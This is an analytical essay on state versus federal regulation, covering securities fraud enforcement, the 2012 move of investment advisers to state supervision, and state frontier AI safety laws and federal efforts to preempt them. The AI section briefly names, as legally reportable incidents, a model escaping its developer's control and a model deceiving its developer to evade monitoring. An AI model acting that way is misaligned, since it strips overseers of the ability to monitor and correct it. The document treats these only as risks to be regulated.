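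The 2008 cases began after the market for auction-rate securities collapsed. These were long-term investments whose interest rates reset at regular auctions, and brokers had sold many of them to ordinary customers as a safe alternative to cash. In February 2008 the auctions failed for lack of bidders, and customers could not get their money out. Massachusetts and New York led the state investigations. Starting that August, Citigroup, UBS, Merrill and other firms agreed to buy back tens of billions of dollars of the securities. The SEC joined several of the settlements.

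These buybacks again came from state investigators pressing national firms into national settlements. But they raised less of a problem about who makes policy, because the settlements mainly required the firms to give customers their money back.

### When a fraud case becomes regulation

When cases settle, courts have few chances to decide how far the states' authority over fraud extends. *Capital Research & Management Co. v. Brown* (2007), a California Court of Appeal decision, is useful because the companies litigated instead of settling.

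Capital Research managed the American Funds, a family of 29 mutual funds with about $600 billion in assets, and a related company distributed their shares through more than 2,000 brokers. According to California's attorney general, the distributor had around 100 "shelf-space" agreements, most of them oral and undisclosed. It paid certain brokers extra in return for preferred access to their sales staff. A customer who didn't know about the payments might think that a broker had recommended a fund on its merits.

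The funds' documents mentioned additional payments to the top 100 dealers. The companies said this disclosure was enough and that only federal law could require more. On the day the attorney general sued them for fraud, they filed their own suit to establish that NSMIA preempted his case. The trial judge agreed.

The appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted that the state's case fell within NSMIA's ban, because an order against the companies would at least indirectly affect how they used the funds' documents. But it held that the savings clause allowed the case to proceed. The case was an enforcement action for fraud concerning the sale of covered securities, brought under state law by an officer who did the work of a securities commission.

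The court held that California could sue the distributor and the adviser for concealing their own agreements with brokers, even if that encouraged the funds to change their disclosure documents, but could not sue the funds to make them rewrite those documents. The court also rejected the trial court's view that the savings clause protected only traditional fraud claims, which require an intent to deceive. That ruling helps states whose statutes, like the Martin Act, do not require intent.

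The court's reading of the savings clause is convincing. As the judges pointed out, the companies could not say what the clause would still allow if it did not allow this case. The court's distinction between the funds and the companies that ran them is weaker. A mutual fund usually has no staff of its own, so the people who would revise its prospectus may work for the adviser that the state is suing. The House committee had also accepted in 1996 that a fraud judgment could restrict the use of a prospectus, so the test cannot depend only on who the defendant is.

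A better test is what the state has to prove. If it must show that a particular defendant hid or misstated something important, it is enforcing a ban on fraud. If it can win just by showing that a document lacks information the state would like every fund to provide, it is regulating disclosure, which NSMIA forbids. A law that requires no proof of intent makes the two harder to tell apart, because a state can describe almost any missing detail as a misleading omission. The distinction then depends mostly on the requirement that the omission be material.

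Another California appeals court reached a similar result later in 2007, in *People v. Edward D. Jones & Co*. The brokerage Edward Jones had allegedly failed to disclose $300 million in extra payments for promoting certain funds. According to Courthouse News, the court concluded that NSMIA "expressly permitted" this type of action. The two decisions don't bind courts outside California. Neither court considered a settlement in which a firm accepts terms that a judge could not have ordered.

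### How typical these cases were

In *Policing Public Companies* (2013), Amanda Rose and Larry LeBlanc measured how often states pursue large companies. They read 5,441 annual reports for fiscal years 2004 to 2006 from 1,977 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and recorded the lawsuits and investigations each company considered important enough to disclose. About 27% of the companies disclosed some kind of securities litigation.

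The state cases resembled Spitzer's. About 85% concerned scandals in the financial industry, and 68% targeted companies from outside the state. States rarely pursued a large company on their own, since 91% of the cases had a related federal action or investigation and 67% had related private lawsuits. The percentages don't show whether state or federal regulators acted first, so they fit both the complaint that states duplicate federal work and the states' claim that they prompt federal regulators to act.

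Only 34% of states elected their securities regulator, but those states brought 80% of the cases. After controlling for other factors, Rose and LeBlanc found that states with elected regulators brought cases at more than four times the rate of the others. Where the elected regulator was a Democrat, the rate was nearly seven times as high. A former state securities commissioner, writing in the National Law Review, took this as support for appointing regulators, since appointees don't have to raise campaign money.

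The finding suggests that ambition affects which cases states bring. It doesn't show that the cases were bad, since an elected official may also be more willing to take on a powerful firm. The sample is also limited to three years when the research and mutual-fund scandals were still producing litigation, and it leaves out private companies and any case a company considered too small to mention.

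The Wall Street cases were exceptional. State securities regulators bring more than twice as many enforcement actions each year as the SEC, but these mostly concern local frauds with individual victims and often small losses, and they overlap little with federal cases. The Wall Street cases are therefore a poor reason to restrict all state fraud enforcement, as Section 8(b) came close to doing, though a few such cases were enough to change a national industry. Rose, in *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence*, doubts that having so many enforcers deters fraud efficiently, but concedes that further research is unlikely to settle the matter.

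If a few firms serve the whole country, one state with a strong fraud law can set national terms for them without passing a new rule. A law that divides authority should therefore specify what remedies a state may obtain, as well as what cases it may bring.

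## Moving investment advisers from federal to state supervision

In 2012 more than 2,100 investment advisers moved from SEC to state supervision, with no change in their legal duties. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), the economists Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar used the move to compare how well federal and state regulators enforced the same rules. The Wall Street research cases showed what one determined state could do to large banks, but revealed little about routine supervision.

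An investment adviser manages clients' money or recommends investments for a fee. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, meaning it must put their interests before its own. Advisers range from very large firms to small ones like Abens Financial Services, where two people managed $43.5 million for 73 clients.

### From $25 million to $100 million

Before 1996, the SEC and the states shared authority over investment advisers. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act (NSMIA) then divided advisers by size. According to *The IA Switch*, NASAA's account of the later move of advisers to state supervision, the states took firms that managed up to $25 million and the SEC took most of the larger ones.

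The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the threshold for federal supervision to $100 million. Bernard Madoff's fraud had come to light at the end of 2008 and Allen Stanford's soon after, and both drew attention to how rarely the SEC examined advisers. The act also made the SEC responsible for many hedge-fund advisers that had been exempt. The Senate Banking Committee expected the SEC to uncover more major frauds by concentrating on the largest firms, while the states provided "more effective surveillance" of smaller ones.

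State regulators had lobbied for the change. Denise Voigt Crawford, then the Texas securities commissioner, recalled that the states had lost a lot of authority in NSMIA and did not want to lose more, so "the best defense was a good offense". To answer doubts about their capacity, all fifty states signed an agreement to share resources.

An Ohio adviser managing $90 million, for example, was supervised by the SEC under NSMIA. In 2012 it had to give up its SEC registration and register with Ohio, and possibly with other states where it had clients. A firm of the same size in New York would have stayed with the SEC because New York did not examine advisers, as would one in Wyoming, which did not regulate advisers at all. If a rising market later lifted the Ohio firm's assets above $110 million, the firm had to register with the SEC again.

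The states had prepared for up to 4,000 new firms, but rising share prices lifted many advisers' assets above the threshold for federal supervision before the move took effect. Only a little more than half of NASAA's members asked for authority to hire more staff. The SEC's workload did not shrink much either, because it took on about 1,500 private-fund advisers at around the same time, which kept the total number it supervised steady, according to InvestmentNews' *Majority of RIAs should move under state regulation*.

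### What happened to complaints

Charoenwong and colleagues studied 6,772 firms that were registered with the SEC in 2011 and managed less than $1 billion. Of these, 2,089 moved to state supervision and 4,683 stayed with the SEC. Between 2009 and 2014 the firms employed almost 90,000 representatives, the people who advise clients.

The economists used client complaints to measure the quality of service. A client who suspects unsuitable advice, a hidden conflict of interest or theft can complain to a regulator for free, and the complaint appears in a public database. In an average year, 1.07% of representatives received at least one complaint. Nearly half of all complaints were denied, but the economists counted those too, because the outcome might depend on how good the regulator was.

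A simple comparison of the moved firms before and after 2012 would have been misleading, because complaints were falling as the financial crisis receded. In the whole sample, the share of representatives with a complaint dropped from 1.69% in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014. The economists therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect of the move = (change at firms that moved) − (change at firms that stayed)*

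If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the subtraction removes that trend and leaves the effect of changing regulators. Their complaint rates followed similar paths until 2011 and then separated. Compared with representatives at firms that stayed, those at firms that moved became 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more likely to receive a complaint in a given year, an increase equal to 30% to 40% of the average rate. The result held when the economists compared representatives in the same city and when they followed the same individuals over time. The gap remained in 2015.

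The estimate implies that only about 20 more representatives received a complaint each year, out of about 5,800 at the moved firms in a typical year. But many of the added complaints were serious. The rate of complaints alleging at least $100,000 in damages rose by 55% of its average. Clients more often alleged that a representative had misrepresented an investment or breached a fiduciary duty, while allegations of outright fraud did not rise measurably. This looks more like careless or self-interested advice than theft.

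### Where the gap was largest

The gap was widest in states whose regulators had the fewest staff per adviser. The economists estimated that it would have disappeared in a state with about four staff for every ten advisers, well above the average. They used staffing figures from 1999 so that the move could not have influenced the numbers. The gap was also smaller in states that paid their examiners more.

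Changes in budgets support the same conclusion. In the quarter of states where the regulator's budget grew most between 2009 and 2012, complaints at firms that moved to state supervision hardly rose relative to those at firms that stayed under federal supervision. Most states did not increase the regulator's budget. The new registrations brought in more fees, but these went to the state government, and the regulator had to ask for a share. State finances were tight after the crisis, and few governors agreed. The fees that states kept under the 1996 settlement also did not guarantee the regulator any funding.

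Distance also mattered, since almost none of the gap came from representatives who worked within 50 miles of the state regulator's office. NASAA had argued that states would supervise advisers better because they were closer to them, and this result supports the idea that proximity helps. But much of a state can be a long drive from its capital, and a short-staffed regulator will not make the trip often.

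Clients with the least money fared worst. The gap appeared almost entirely at firms where more than three-quarters of the clients fell below the accredited-investor thresholds. It was also concentrated among representatives with past complaints, and it was larger for representatives who also worked as brokers, who often earn commissions on what they sell. Firms with few local competitors also saw a larger increase, perhaps because their clients had few alternatives.

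Regulators did not respond to the additional complaints with more disciplinary action. The likelihood that a representative would be disciplined after a complaint fell by about 3.5 percentage points at firms that moved to state supervision, relative to firms that stayed under federal supervision. This estimate is only weakly significant, so it adds a little support to the other results but is not enough evidence by itself.

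### Other explanations for the gap

Complaints rose most where regulators were poorly staffed and distant. This suggests that the increase did not come from better supervision, such as local regulators being easier to reach or better at helping clients recognize bad advice.

The move might also have changed how clients complained, although the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the NASD, kept the complaint records both before and after it. In an online appendix, Charoenwong and colleagues compared the complaint forms of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., which ranged from a nine-page document to an invitation to write a letter. They found no sign that easier forms explained the gap, although they collected the forms in 2018, several years after the move. The gap also lasted for years, whereas complaints saved up for the new regulator would have produced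 a burst in 2012.

The economists reject the explanation that clients watched their advisers more closely because they knew supervision had weakened. The gap was concentrated among less wealthy clients, who were the least likely to have heard about the change. This argument is reasonable, but clients who know little about investing are also less likely to notice bad advice, so complaints may understate how much service deteriorated for them.

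The comparison group is a more serious problem. In a commentary on a 2018 draft, *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, the economist Jonathan Reuter pointed out that the firms that moved had more unsophisticated clients, and that many of the firms that stayed were far larger. He recommended leaving out firms with more than $300 million in assets. In the published paper, leaving them out reduces the estimated effect on complaints per firm by about 30%. The paper also compares the firms that moved with mid-sized firms in New York and Wyoming that had similar assets but stayed with the SEC, and again finds a gap.

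Reuter also suggested comparing the firms that moved with smaller ones that states had always supervised, which would have shown whether complaints were rising at small firms generally. The published comparisons between advisers use only SEC-registered firms, so they don't rule out a general rise.

The evidence is weakest for firms like the $90 million adviser in Ohio. When the economists looked only at firms within $10 million of the $100 million line, where the two groups should be most alike, they found only weak statistical evidence that firms below the line drew more complaints. Few firms fall in that band, and assets recorded in 2011 did not reliably predict which regulator a firm would have in 2012, so the test is too imprecise to confirm or overturn the main result.

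The $100 million cutoff appears to be newer than the economists say. They describe it as left over from 1996 and take that as evidence that Congress did not choose it with the quality of these firms in mind. But NSMIA set the line at $25 million in 1996, and by NASAA's account state regulators analyzed data on advisers before asking Congress for $100 million. The error matters little to the study, since nothing suggests that anyone based the figure on complaint rates.

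Part of the gap could also come from better supervision of the firms that stayed with the SEC. The move was supposed to give SEC examiners more time for those firms, and the economists acknowledge that this makes the size of the effect uncertain. But the SEC's new hedge-fund work probably took up much of that time.

A 2017 draft of the study, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct*, put the increase at 60%, higher than the later estimate. No one appears to have published a replication, though later researchers cite the study as evidence that the SEC is stricter than the states. The finding that advisers gave worse service where the regulator had fewer resources is the most convincing, because it fits several independent measures. The study does not show that a state regulator would do worse than the SEC with the same money and staff.

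### Advisers and brokers who change regulators

A weak regulator can also attract people whom a stricter one has disciplined. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) followed brokers who left FINRA's supervision. Many already held a state insurance license, which lets the holder sell annuities. Some annuities closely resemble investment funds.

After serious misconduct, brokers with an insurance license became almost 36 percentage points more likely to give up their FINRA registration. For brokers with no other license, the increase was between 1.6 and 3.3 points. In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules to push out brokers with bad records, and thousands left. When the researchers checked, 98% of those who left still had a state registration to sell insurance. One man FINRA barred in 2008 held five kinds of insurance license in Florida in 2022.

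Brokers were more likely to make this move in states where the insurance regulator had a small budget and imposed few fines. The study covers insurance departments, not the state securities offices that took over advisers in 2012, so it adds no direct evidence about those offices. Most states also refused to supply misconduct records for insurance sellers or had no usable ones. But the results suggest that when several regulators oversee similar work, a strict rule from one may simply send the worst people to another.

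### What state regulators do well

States license individual representatives as well as firms, while the SEC registers only firms. In 2012, applicants withdrew 3,564 license applications during state vetting, 27% more than the year before, and states denied or revoked 736 licenses, according to InvestmentNews' *After 'the switch,' state regulators pounced on advisers changing jurisdiction* (2013). Some applicants may have withdrawn for innocent reasons. Still, keeping a dishonest person out of the business prevents complaints years later, and a study of firms that already existed in 2011 measures little of that benefit.

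State examiners also find problems that clients may never notice. NASAA reported that in 2024 the most common reasons for enforcement after an examination included improper fees, breaches of fiduciary duty and failure to register.

In 2025 states received 4,690 complaints about the financial mistreatment of older investors and opened 1,977 investigations, according to NASAA's *Enforcement Statistics* (2026). They opened another 215 into "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends someone online over weeks or months before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. States also work together on cases too small for any single customer to pursue. One group of states investigated large brokerage firms that had charged unreasonable minimum commissions on small trades, and won $27.25 million for customers.

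State regulators handled 9,044 investigations in 2025, and their cases led to prison sentences totaling 350 years. These totals show that the states are active, but they cover all kinds of securities fraud and do not measure how well states supervise advisers. They also combine well-staffed offices with very small ones, so they are little help in judging how well an investor is protected in any particular state.

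### Federal examinations and enforcement

The SEC is a flawed benchmark because it had too few people to examine advisers even before NSMIA. In *Panel Discussion Regarding the Oversight of Investment Advisers* (2023), the Consumer Federation of America wrote that these examinations had been underfunded for at least three decades. FINRA, by contrast, typically examines more than half of its brokerage firms every year.

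The shortage is probably getting worse. The number of SEC-registered advisers reached a record in 2025, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026). Mondaq's *SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers* noted that the SEC's plans for 2026 examinations reflected reduced resources. When an agency has more firms to examine and fewer resources, it usually examines each firm less often.

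SEC enforcement has also declined. The agency brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025, the lowest number in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026) of the law firm Sidley Austin. Foley & Lardner (2026) reported that more than half came before President Trump's inauguration in January, although the new leadership had more than eight months of the fiscal year left.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
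|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 |
| State enforcement actions | 1,183 | 1,036 |
| Money the SEC returned to investors | About $345 million | $262 million |
| Restitution that states secured | More than $190 million | More than $437 million |

The SEC figures are for fiscal years. The state figures for 2024 come from NASAA (2025). Money returned and restitution secured are different measures, because a defendant may never pay what a regulator wins.

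The SEC's headline figure of $17.9 billion in monetary orders for fiscal 2025 is misleading. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of it to the judgment in the long-running Stanford fraud case. Without that judgment and amounts the SEC treated as already satisfied in other proceedings, the total was about $2.7 billion, based on figures in Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026).

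In its explanation, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC says the previous leadership rushed out cases before the inauguration and spent too much effort on record-keeping violations. The agency says it now concentrates on fraud, and that such cases can take two years or more to produce results. This may be true, but a drop in enforcement would look the same at first. Results for fiscal 2026, the first full year under the new leadership, are a better test, but they may still come too early to settle the question.

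The published totals do not suggest that states took over the cases the SEC dropped. States brought about 12% fewer actions in 2025 than in 2024, although they secured much more restitution. The SEC referred 158 matters to them in 2025, but the figure does not show how many of these the SEC had decided not to pursue itself. The SEC also closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025, but this total cannot be compared with earlier years because the SEC had never disclosed the number before.

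Firms under state supervision now manage more than $360 billion, and Congress or the SEC may soon shift advisers between regulators again, according to InvestmentNews' *State-registered RIAs' assets top $360B as firm count slips, NASAA says*. The 2012 move shows that a transfer of authority can weaken enforcement even when the rules stay the same. Before a legislature gives work to another regulator, it should check that the regulator has enough staff and that any fees attached to the work cover its cost.

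## State frontier AI laws and the attempts to override them, 2025 to 2026

Congress has not passed a law on how companies build frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. A federal takeover of frontier model regulation would displace at least part of these laws. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to block state AI laws, mostly without offering federal rules to replace them.

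### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it was the first law of its kind in the country and took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law uses the same computing threshold for frontier models as Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and counts computing used in any later fine-tuning toward it. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving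 expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

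The law lets each developer set its own thresholds for acceptable risk, and a developer breaks the law only if it ignores them. Companies with lax frameworks can therefore comply more easily than companies with strict ones. The main check on this is publication, which lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. No state official has to approve the model first, so in securities law terms this is a disclosure system without merit review.

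Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are at immediate risk. Such incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers send the same office regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The law also lets safety employees who report serious dangers sue a developer that retaliates against them.

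Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the law probably depends more on publicity and whistleblowers than on fines. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incident reports no earlier than 2027, so there is little official evidence yet of how well the reporting works.

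### New York and Illinois

An earlier, tougher version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred companies from releasing models that posed "unreasonable" risks, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to revise it, and signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revisions as aligning the act with California's law.

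The revised text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban the release of risky models. It creates an office dedicated to the law within the Department of Financial Services, which California lacks. The office can write rules and require further reports. Before large developers develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must file a statement identifying themselves and their major owners. They also each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. The state offices that took over regulation of investment advisers in 2012 had no such guaranteed funding. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

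Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that followed a weak framework.

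| Duty | Building or release? | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Mostly building | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new model | Release | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Report risks of internal use | Use inside the company | About every three months | About every three months | About every three months |
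| Report critical safety incidents | Both | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| File an ownership statement | Both | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Both | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Both | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

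In New York and Illinois, too, the attorney general sues for these penalties, and neither act gives private citizens a right to sue.

Some of the duties in these laws are hard to classify as regulating either development or deployment. A developer publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, but much of a large developer's report describes tests it ran earlier. Internal use is even harder to classify, because all three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own research has not deployed it, but must still report on its risks. If the federal government took over development and left deployment to the states, each statute would fall partly under federal authority and partly under state authority.

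### How much the state laws conflict

The differences between the state laws are still modest for frontier developers, although Levi and colleagues call the laws an "emerging patchwork". The three legislatures used nearly identical definitions and thresholds, and a company can meet most of the requirements with one safety framework and one release report if it reports incidents by the shorter deadline. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also groups the laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

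The stronger complaint is that state requirements could multiply and diverge. Illinois copied California's law and added audits within ten months, and a fourth state could add a different kind of audit or require its own tests. New York's office can also add reporting requirements without new legislation.

All three laws include a way to reduce duplication if the federal government sets its own standards. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard required comparable audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom presenting the law as a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The main difference from preemption is that each state judges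 whether the federal rule is good enough.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt to stop state AI laws came in May 2025, before any of these three had passed. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs.

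*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws tried to save it by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting generally applicable laws and applying it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. The tally overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing.

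The moratorium contained no federal rules for AI, but most supporters said Congress would write a national framework later. Bullock objects that a ban on state laws would have made such a framework less likely, because Congress could no longer trade preemption for federal safety rules. The argument is persuasive because a company that already has relief from state law has little reason to support a federal law that would impose new duties on it.

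Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They had not published the proposed text when Bullock wrote about it that month, and he thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed. The final bill did not include preemption.

### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing several federal agencies to pressure states over their AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, and ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the states could continue to enforce theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them.

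The order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws (quoted in Ropes & Gray, 2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. States with laws on the list could lose federal broadband funds not needed to build networks, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). The order also gave assignments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.

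LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, identifies two main legal theories in the order. The first is that existing federal rules already preempt some state AI laws. This is a weak argument against the frontier laws because they have so few federal rules on frontier models to conflict with. The second is that state laws interfere too much with interstate commerce. Courts read the Constitution as limiting such interference even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork production that mostly affected farms in other states.

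A third theory, that the laws compel speech, could be more dangerous for SB 53 and its successors. The order told Commerce to look for laws that might force companies to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure, so a developer could bring this challenge against them. The states would reply that they are asking for factual information about a product that could cause serious harm.

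In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a National AI Legislative Framework. Barnes & Thornburg cite both as part of the administration's stance on state AI laws. Like the order, the framework displaced no state law by itself, because it only proposed legislation. The bills that followed were more balanced. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft paired preemption with federal duties for large developers, and the later FRONTIER Act would tie the loss of state authority to federal action.

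The order also warned state legislators that a new AI law might bring a lawsuit or cost their state money, but Illinois still passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months later. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. Some of that restraint came from governors well before the order, when Newsom vetoed California's stricter frontier bill in 2024 and Virginia's Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on AI discrimination in 2025.

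### What the order has produced

The Justice Department created the litigation task force with a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. (A separate task force that the department announced in November deals with the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

The Justice Department's first major court action concerned a law Colorado passed in 2024, requiring developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, and the department moved to join the case on April 24.

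The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while allowing some discrimination intended to advance diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force and its complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. The intervention fits the order's purpose, but the department did not use the interstate-commerce argument that the order emphasized.

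Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a planned request to block it. In May the legislature replaced the law. According to PPC Land, the new version passed the state House 57 to 6 and gives consumers information and rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them, starting on January 1, 2027.

The lawsuit may have hastened Colorado's retreat, but the law already faced political opposition within the state. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and in August 2025 he called a special session to amend it. Legislators could not agree on changes at that session, so they postponed the law. It is therefore hard to say how much of the retreat was due to federal pressure.

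In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views without joining the lawsuit. Minnesota's ban belongs to one of the most common types of state AI law. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 22 states that passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent.

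Neither case involved a frontier safety law. The equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53, which has no rules about race or sex.

The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing onerous state laws and still had not released the list when Jenner & Block wrote about the April intervention. The broadband penalty depends on the list, so a state could not know whether its law would cost it money. Such uncertainty can deter legislators, but New York went ahead with its amendments two weeks after the deadline.

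The FCC's assignment under the order was the most directly relevant to frontier developers. The order required the agency to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, as Pillsbury describes, which would have covered much of the same ground as SB 53. The FCC does not appear to have adopted such a standard, and it would have trouble defending one in court because Congress gave it authority over communications services and has never clearly extended that authority to AI models.

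In July 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the proposal, the FTC would use Section 5 against AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers toward goals users did not ask for, including ideological ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC names Colorado's law in the proposal and argues that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push companies into this kind of deception. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for examples of AI systems being subverted "for ideological ends", according to News From The States.

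EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. The second objection is stronger here, because a policy statement announces how an agency plans to enforce a law and does not bind courts. State bans on deceptive practices have also operated alongside Section 5 for decades. In any case, the FTC's theory concerns laws that change the answers a model gives users, and the frontier laws do not change those answers.

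### Who should regulate what

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, want one national rule early. Bullock disagrees but gives the best reasons for their view. A polarized Congress may not get many chances to preempt bad state laws one at a time, and rules that a state adopts too soon can shape an industry long after they stop making sense. But he points out that the state AI laws in force when he wrote, in November 2025, placed no significant burden on developers. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but the three frontier laws mostly require large companies to document and disclose their safety work, and the California and New York legislatures both found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

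A national rule may also be burdensome. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation. If a single national regulator makes a mistake, no state can offer companies an alternative.

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would begin with federal rules for model development and leave most uses of AI to the states. They think transparency rules are a natural starting point, though they also see value in letting states experiment first. In their September 2025 article, they considered conflicting rules for developers a plausible threat that had not yet materialized. By summer 2026, three states had frontier laws. Their case for a federal rule is now stronger, but because the three laws are similar, developers still mostly don't face the conflict they described.

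Bullock agrees that frontier development is mainly a federal matter, but cares more that Congress decide on a federal policy before displacing state laws, and then displace only those that cover the same subject. For example, if Congress passed whistleblower and transparency rules for frontier developers, it could preempt the matching parts of SB 53 and leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. Congress could also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airfares, but only after examining that specific subject. He would keep any preemption short, perhaps two years, so that Congress had to reconsider it.

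Bullock describes a more specific trade proposed by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Large developers would face a federal transparency law slightly stronger than the state ones. In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws in four categories: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock likes the list's precision but thinks the last category is much too broad. Ball probably meant laws on AI therapy, but the wording could also cover many harmless local rules.

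Ball's trade differs from Carnegie's over who would regulate uses of AI, including pricing, discrimination and therapy. Fu and Phillips-Robins would mostly leave these to the states, while Ball would have the states give up some of that authority in exchange for federal rules on development. Ball's trade may appeal to companies that sell AI products in every state, but a tenant harmed by a biased screening tool would gain little from a report on catastrophic risk.

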